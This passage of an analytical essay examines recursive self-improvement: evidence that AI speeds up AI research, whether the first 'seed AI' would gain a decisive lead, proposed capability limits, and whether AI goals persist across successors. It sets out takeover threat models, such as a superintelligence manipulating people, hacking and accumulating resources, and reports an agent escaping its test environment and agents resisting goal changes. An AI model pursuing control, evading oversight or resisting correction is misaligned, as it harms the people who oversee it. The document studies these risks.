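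Readers cannot see the data, so METR's independence matters more. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its work. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, and one member of the team, while discussing a role at the company, received a job offer and declined it. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

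The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster progress. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its review of the report (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

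Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. That conclusion depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the pace could double from that average without reaching the threshold.

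### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra also argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software progress must be three times as fast as before. If computing power used to contribute only half as much as software, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast.

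Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to software progress:

software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power growing as before, tripling software progress then requires nine times as much labour. Cotra rounds the range to between 4 and 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner and takes more and more labour to sustain. That estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

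The agreement is weak evidence, because the result is very sensitive to the starting figure. On the same assumptions, before any allowance for easy ideas running out, a 1.3-fold acceleration requires 2.6 times as much labour, while a threefold one requires 25 times as much. The formula also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If it can't, no increase in labour could fully explain the acceleration, and some of it would have to come from better use of computing power.

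Even so, Cotra's reasoning explains how a researcher could honestly report a 12-fold gain while the company's models improve only twice as fast. It also suggests that the company's overall pace could be a late sign of automation, since AI has to take over much of the labour before the pace doubles.

### AI that improves the training of AI

In a few cases, public evidence links an AI system to a specific improvement in AI training. The clearest case is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). People give AlphaEvolve a program, mark the parts it may change and supply code that scores the results. Google's Gemini models generate edits, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the best versions and includes them as examples in later prompts to Gemini.

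AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, a basic operation in neural networks, so that they run efficiently on Google's chips. This made the calculations 23% faster on average but reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%, because they took up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

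Gemini had therefore helped speed up the training of Gemini, which is the kind of feedback loop that defines a seed AI. But people chose the problems and wrote the scoring code, and training time fell by only 1%. Google would need 69 such savings to halve it. Novikov and colleagues also did not show that the faster training helped AlphaEvolve find its next improvement.

AI has since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against treating 52-fold as the speedup possible in real training, because the test's starting code leaves a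 lot of room for improvement. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains the largest models.

Anthropic's agents have also carried out a whole research project. The problem was how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much of a gap it closed:

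share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The AI agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time.

The agents designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, but humans had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people. The method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic releases, a common problem with small-scale experiments.

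### Research judgement

AI does worse when people leave more of the judgement to it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio describes a test in which experimenters gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents coped with the engineering but did not respond well to feedback, and continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

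Salvaggio connects these failures to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of output that led to correct answers. This works well for mathematics and code. The benchmarks in METR's assessment also consist mostly of problems with checkable answers, so a rapid rise in scores does not show that models are getting better at choosing research questions.

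There is some evidence that AI systems' research judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course, and asked its models what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes before they can replace a researcher who is doing well.

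Anthropic argues that this weakness may not slow progress much, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions, each could guide far more work than before. This argument seems right for the next few years of ordinary improvements. But having people set directions would no longer be enough if the agents produced more results than people could judge. Anthropic already has more promising ideas than it can pursue.

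### Whether a laboratory is a seed AI

Salvaggio also objects to the word "self" in recursive self-improvement. Every improvement needs a signal of what counts as better, and much of that signal now comes from people. Calling the process self-improvement credits the model with work its developers do. Salvaggio adds that copies of one model, left to learn from their own output, may become more alike and repeat themselves.

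The objection is a good one against saying that Claude improves itself. It is weaker against the idea of a seed AI, which requires only that the system's improvements to AI help to produce further ones. The system can be a whole laboratory, including its researchers, AI agents and computers, and in this sense Anthropic and OpenAI each meet the definition. Their models help to build better models, which then replace them in the same work, so part of the system doing the improving gets better with each generation. This is strong self-improvement, but by a system that includes people.

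Laboratories could improve AI before AI did much of the work, so the more important question is how much AI now contributes. METR's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. If the company's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was, and AI would be responsible for about 40% of current progress. The doubling and the 80% are both uncertain, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

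Removing the people would probably have a much larger effect. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. On their own, the AI systems at these companies are therefore seed AIs at most in narrow cases such as AlphaEvolve, where people have set the goal and the test.

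Meeting OpenAI's target for March 2028 would not necessarily change this, because the company describes its automated researcher as working under human supervision. The supervisors might only check for danger, or they might still reject most of the bad ideas. In the second case, improvement would still depend on human judgement, even if AI ran all the experiments.

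## Whether the first seed AI would gain a lasting lead

Some people expect that if a company built an AI that could keep improving AI without human judgement, the company would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Their argument has four steps.

1. There is a threshold of ability above which AI improves itself much faster than people could improve it.
2. One project crosses this threshold before any other.
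3. Its AI then improves so quickly that rivals fall further and further behind.
4. The project, or the AI itself, turns the lead into control over everyone else.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A project that crossed the threshold first would not stay far ahead if progress afterwards were slow. A company with by far the best AI would still have to obey the law and buy chips from suppliers, unless its AI let it avoid both.

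### Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If the takeoff took hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it took many years, several projects could go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate. If it took months, either outcome would be possible.

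Bostrom compared these takeoff times with past technology races, in which the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. The first American satellite followed the Soviet one by four months, and the first Soviet atomic bomb followed the American one by four years. With gaps like these, a takeoff of a few weeks would be over before the rival could catch up, but a takeoff of ten years would leave it enough time. Because Bostrom expected a fast or medium takeoff, he considered it a serious possibility that one project would gain a decisive advantage.

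The atomic bomb also gave its first owner a lead that did not turn into control. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years but did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. Bostrom thought an AI might show less restraint. Human leaders are often unwilling to risk what they have for a much larger gain, and they depend on subordinates who might refuse to cooperate. Neither limit would apply to an AI whose goals were always better served by more resources and whose copies all shared those goals.

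An AI would also need the means to take control. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's main argument, Bostrom thinks a seed superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. The book lists six abilities that would help it do so: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI with some of these abilities could use them to gain the others. For example, it could steal money by hacking and spend it on computing power.

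This part of the argument is about a superintelligence, but an AI that has only just become able to improve AI design might be no better than people at strategy or manipulation. It would first have to improve a long way without its rivals catching up or its developers stopping it, so how much its lead grows in that time matters a great deal.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that two projects follow the same path, but one reaches every level of ability six months before the other. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of T months makes the leader

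2^(T/D)

times as capable as its rival.

| Time per doubling | Six-month lead | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

If capability is measured by how much the same hardware can do, and it doubles every year, a rival six months behind the leading project could catch up by buying 40% more chips. If capability doubles every month, the rival is six doublings behind and would need 64 times as many chips.

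If the rival stays the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage in software efficiency grows when progress accelerates and shrinks when progress slows. In the accelerating case worked out earlier (λ = 1.2), a six-month lead equals about half a doubling at the start. After 87 months, the leader has completed about 20 doublings and its rival about 15, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient. In the slowing case (λ = 0.7), the leader's software is only about 5% more efficient than its rival's by the time the leader has completed ten doublings, though the lead is still six months.

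But the rival still reaches every level six months after the leader. If progress eventually levels off, the leader slows down first and the rival catches up. For the lead to last, the leader would have to use the fast period to stop the rival from following, for example by buying up the supply of chips, sabotaging the rival's computers or persuading a government to shut the rival down. A short period of great advantage might be enough, which is why Bostrom defined the advantage by what its holder could do with it, not by how long it would last on its own.

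The example also assumes that neither project affects the other's speed. But a leader might sell its better AI and spend the money on computing power, which would lengthen its lead. A rival might also learn from the leader, which would shorten the lead.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether improvement would be local to one project or spread through the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

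Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the tools form a cycle in which each helps improve the next. UberTool plans to push such a cycle as far as it will go, keep its main improvements secret, and then, once its costs are low enough, suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Rapid periods of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

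His best example was Douglas Engelbart, who came closer to trying the plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated them, along with video conferencing and email, to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone else. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

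Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He thought that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team that keeps its work secret cuts itself off from that community. For the same reason, he expected AI projects that shared parts and standards with others to do better than those that worked alone.

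Yudkowsky's strongest example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor, but humans now control the planet and chimpanzees never came close to doing so. He thought brains differed from Engelbart's tools mainly in how early gains help produce later ones and in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's mouse helped engineers work faster at a screen but didn't change their brains. In the terms used earlier, his team achieved only weak self-improvement. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

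Each example is an imperfect guide to AI. Engelbart's team could not redesign its members, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that can redesign itself. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, hire humans or read about how humans think, whereas an AI company's rivals can copy its technology, hire its staff and read about its methods, or do something close to this.

Hanson made a similar point when he compared earlier transitions. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the transitions to farming and industry left many competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors in the later transitions. This explanation fits the recent history of AI quite well. Google researchers published the transformer, the most important design behind current models, in 2017. Within a few years OpenAI was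 leading the field with models built on it, so the invention gave Google no lasting lead. But Google chose to publish the design, and companies now keep far more of their research secret.

### Gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, questioned the threshold itself in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that many people are trying to build useful AI, and that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. Before anyone has an AI that is extremely good at AI research, several developers will probably have one that is fairly good at it. Those earlier systems will already have sped up research and changed the economy, so when the first extremely good one arrives, many others will be nearly as capable.

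Christiano gave this view a testable definition. In a slow takeoff, world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

He also answered the example of chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once selection happened to favour it. AI developers deliberately look for whatever makes their systems more useful, and with so many people looking, someone would probably soon notice an easy gain of that size.

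OpenAI has come to a similar position. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It contrasts this with a discontinuous world, where the only way to prepare is to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was very weak by present standards, for this reason. In a continuous world, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

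The main difficulty for Christiano's view is that gradual gains in ability can produce sudden gains in speed. By Amdahl's law, research goes ten times as fast if AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%. A company whose AI systems did 99% of the work would therefore advance ten times as fast as one whose systems did 90%, even though their lists of automated tasks might look nearly the same. Waiting for experiments would probably narrow the difference, because it would slow down both companies.

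If AI keeps improving after it reaches the human level, Genewein and colleagues expect a series of transformative changes rather than a single one when AGI arrives. Much of this series would come from ordinary abilities getting cheaper. On a cautious estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Buyers could switch between suppliers, and the kind of thinking AI can do now would become a commodity.

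A company could hardly keep control of the world with abilities that anyone could buy for $1,000, but this does not apply to abilities the leader has just developed. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests between opponents, such as cyberattack and defence, where having the best system may matter even if a slightly worse one is almost free. They also do not rule out accelerating progress, so some steps in their series could come very close together. A company months ahead at such a time might gain a decisive advantage even though no single step was decisive.

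### What shrinks a lead and what widens it

During the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. Leaked information and shared standards narrow the gap because they let rivals copy what works. More competitors means a smaller gap between first and second place, but a larger one between the best and the average. The gap tends to widen when one win makes the next easier, when the first to arrive can easily seize a resource and then defend it, or when success depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones.

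Leaks may be the biggest threat to an AI company's lead. Soviet spies passed on details of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories. Someone who stole the weights of a foundation model could run it as soon as they had enough chips. If the model was good at AI research, the thief could also use it to develop better models, as the leader would. In the lead-time example, a leak that cut the lead from six months to two would reduce a 64-fold advantage to fourfold.

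Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing anything. Customers of a public model can train other models to imitate its answers, and even a single published chart can help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's published training results give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

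Limited computing power shrinks a lead if new ideas need large experiments, because the leader then can't make full use of its extra AI researchers. Copying an idea that is known to work takes much less computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, often far fewer. He added that people tend to overestimate this figure. If a leading model takes less computing power than outsiders assume, more rivals could have enough to train one once they knew how. Discovering the method may still have taken many more calculations than the final training run.

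Slow physical production would limit what the leader could do, but it would also make it harder for rivals to catch up. A seed AI might make its software 64 times as efficient in six months, but nobody can build a chip factory in that time, so the leader would have little more hardware than before. That would limit how quickly it could turn better research into factories or weapons. Its rivals could not build factories quickly either, so they could not make up for worse software with more chips.

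A company with a seed AI could also widen its lead by not selling it. Rivals can study any model that customers can use. If the company kept its best model for internal research, it would give up revenue that it might need for computing power, but its lead would be harder for rivals to see and copy.

### How far apart developers are in late 2026

The leading American companies are very close in capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and was closer to the top than any Google model since February.

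Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is larger for hacking, one of the abilities on Bostrom's list. The top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

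Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and makes it about 4.4 months. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lead-time formula gives an advantage of

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74,

which is the figure Mozilla reports. At a given moment, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. The same lag would be worth 21 times if the length doubled every month. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, which would let them draw level in about 11 months if both trends continued. Mozilla also observes, however, that the gap opens up again with each new round of releases.

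These comparisons cover only released models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If a company uses its best models internally for three months before releasing them, a rival that seems three months behind is six months behind the company's best model. Rivals may also hold back models, so the public figures could understate or overstate the lead.

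Computing power is a bigger obstacle for Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This figure compares two sites, not two countries. For illustration, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power could run the leader's present workload in about two years if the computing power it required fell to a quarter each year. A two-year delay would be moderate at today's pace of progress but very long if capability were doubling every month.

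The leading companies do not seem to expect to remain the only ones with powerful AI. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer and closer to today's frontier. Its president, Greg Brockman, describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best AI can help people strengthen their defences before attackers have something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes about a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI.

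So far, AI has sped up research without leaving any company in the lead. This is evidence against a low threshold, because AI already does a substantial part of the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if one of them no longer needed human judgement. Today's gaps of three to seven months would be enough for a decisive advantage if progress became as fast as Bostrom imagined.

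### Whether "first" has a clear meaning

The argument assumes that one project crosses the threshold first, but people could reasonably disagree about which one did. If human researchers are counted as part of the system, at least two laboratories already qualify as seed AIs. Other possible thresholds are AI writing most of the code, AI doubling the pace of progress, and progress continuing without human ideas. Different companies could be first to pass different thresholds. METR's work at Anthropic showed that even one threshold is hard to date, because whether the pace has doubled depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. If the uncertainty about the date is as large as the gap between companies, nobody can tell which was first.

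A lasting lead would be even harder to gain if the seed AI were a collective spread over several firms. In the earlier example, three firms sell a coding agent, a data-checking service and a tool for speeding up chips. Suppose their products together improve by 10% a month, but by only 2% if any firm leaves. Over a year, the collective would become about 3.1 times as capable if the firms stayed together, but only about 1.3 times as capable if one left. The collective might be the first seed AI, but no firm in it would have a lead over the other two, and each could threaten to leave if it did not get a fair share of the gains.

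Hanson's list includes this situation. When firms need supplies from one another, a gain for one partly benefits its suppliers, and firms that own shares in each other have less reason to mind if another wins. Both arrangements make it less likely that a single firm ends up in control.

A collective seed AI could begin with no leader and later acquire one if the firms stopped needing one another. If the coding agent learned to find errors in data and speed up chips, its owner could leave the network and keep improving it alone. A firm that owned the foundation model on which all the products ran could also gain a lead. It could raise its prices, or cut the others off once it had learned enough from their work.

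The firms might also have a joint lead over everyone outside the network. They would need to agree on how to use it, which is harder for several companies than for one, but companies do sometimes form cartels. AI agents working for different owners might also cooperate more closely than the owners intended. It might then make little difference to people outside the network whether one firm or several held the lead.

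### Agreed limits on capability

If leads are short, no company can slow down for long without losing its place. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and others signed a statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories do not ask for a pause, but they want a way to slow down together if AI research becomes automated faster than people can learn to control the results.

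On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present competition as useful partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had suggested that companies could agree to cap how much the abilities of the best systems grow each year. The new proposal would limit the level of ability instead of its growth.

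Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause set the company back against its competitors. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

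Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probability p(i) to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then

loss = −(ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)) / N,

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

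On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He wrote that uncertainty about alignment means companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

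One problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's measure of overall ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

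Companies could also make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but a less obvious trick could be enough. If a model gave one token in a hundred a thousandth of the probability it should, its perplexity would rise by about 7%.

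Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit could also fail to prevent a sudden lead. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using them. A company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly, perhaps almost to where AI would have been without the limit. If methods became three times as efficient each year and companies held back for two years, a company that then broke the agreement could make a ninefold gain in efficiency as fast as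 it could train a new model, while the others were still at the limit. The agreement would then have helped to create a situation close to the one in Bostrom's argument.

Larsen and colleagues also think that further training might turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could build more capable AI without breaking a limit on perplexity. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and could be improved, but they would prefer that it also restrict the search for better pretraining methods.

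Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most relevant to a seed AI, because it could reveal a growing lead before released products did. But outsiders can't easily check it, because companies have reason to keep the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's assessment.

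## What a seed AI would pass on to its successors

The first seed AI could shape the future even if its owner never gained a lasting lead. If every system gave its successor the same goals, the hundredth system would pursue what the first one pursued, whoever owned it by then. This could happen only if each system tried to preserve its goals and succeeded.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

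*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which are only a means. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent would revise its subgoals whenever it learned something new.

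*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers as well, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. It judges the change by the goals it has beforehand, so it would accept only if

E[U | change] > E[U | no change],

where U is its present utility function. The new robot might enjoy checkers enormously, but U counts only chess.

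Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad goal. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) makes a similar point about people: some become kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who became more intelligent might not.

If this is right, people have their best chance to influence the goals of later systems before the first seed AI starts work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people's one advantage is making the first move, and asked whether they could set the seed AI's initial conditions so that they would survive an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2001) had already concluded in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an AI's good behaviour must not depend on its having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would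 fail as it improved. Ideally, he wrote, the AI would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well meant, and would redesign itself if someone found a better approach. The first goals would therefore have to be stable enough to last but still let the AI correct mistakes in them.

A system's reason to preserve its goals also has little effect if it cannot copy them reliably. If each system passes on its goals with probability p, the goals survive n generations with probability pⁿ. They have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations at p = 0.99, and a 35% chance of surviving ten at p = 0.9.

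An agent might also change its goals deliberately because it has a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It could also drop part of its goals if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. A system with very few resources might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some goals to avoid destruction.

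The larger doubt is whether AI systems will have definite final goals at all. Developers don't write a utility function into a foundation model. Training gives the model many tendencies, which may conflict or depend on the situation, so it might have no single goal to protect.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even an agent with definite goals needs a way to know that its successor will serve them. The most demanding standard is proof, as in the Gödel machine. Suppose a parent AI acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Its planned successor would follow the same rule and use the same T but find proofs faster.

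1. The parent can't check each of the successor's future actions, because it would have to do all the successor's thinking itself.
2. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves in T that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
3. To get this guarantee, the parent must prove in T statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that T can prove such a statement only if it can already prove φ.
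5. If T could prove the statement for every φ, it could therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

A parent AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Logicians can construct a series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system can prove that the one before it is reliable. But a parent that used T₁₀ would have to give its successor T₉, and after ten generations the series would have no weaker system left. A seed AI needs successors that reason at least as well as it does.

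Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. One suggestion in the discussion of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents*, an introduction to their paper, is that the parent require every later system to act only on proofs in T and to pass on the same rule. This would stop later systems from adopting better logic. It also wouldn't solve the original problem, because the parent still couldn't prove that proofs in T can be trusted.

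People rely on mathematics without such a guarantee, and an AI could also settle for high confidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. In the paper, a property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it later, so the property repeats from one version to the next like tiles across a floor.

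Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, by its expected utility. Every policy that includes rewriting itself has a counterpart that behaves identically without the rewriting. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. If only behaviour affects expected utility, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never gains by rewriting itself. Nobody could build a powerful agent that settles everything in one calculation, though, and Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later version of itself.

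A more realistic agent makes each choice as it arises, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q dollars on average and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below a third. An agent that pessimistic ends up with $5 instead of $10, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

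The theorem for this kind of agent assumes that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what they wanted to explain. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes another assumption from the same paper. It shows that an agent's errors in predicting its own later choices carry over to the result without growing. However, the agent can fully trust itself only if these errors shrink towards zero as it learns.

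These results remove a logical barrier to trust between generations, but they don't give an AI a way to check a successor much more capable than itself. AI companies test new models but prove almost nothing about them, so for now the evidence on what successors inherit has to come from experiments.

### Whether an AI would refuse to build a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that an AI that wants to preserve its goals may have reason not to improve itself. People have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals they can't control. An AI that couldn't control its successor's goals would have the same reason to fear the successor, and would do better not to build it.

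Suppose AI1, which people trained to make paper clips, considers building a more capable AI2. AI1 could give AI2 its own objective function, the formula used to score it in training. But if the formula counts only the clips a system makes itself, AI2 would compete with AI1 for metal. AI1 could avoid this by having both systems share a single score.

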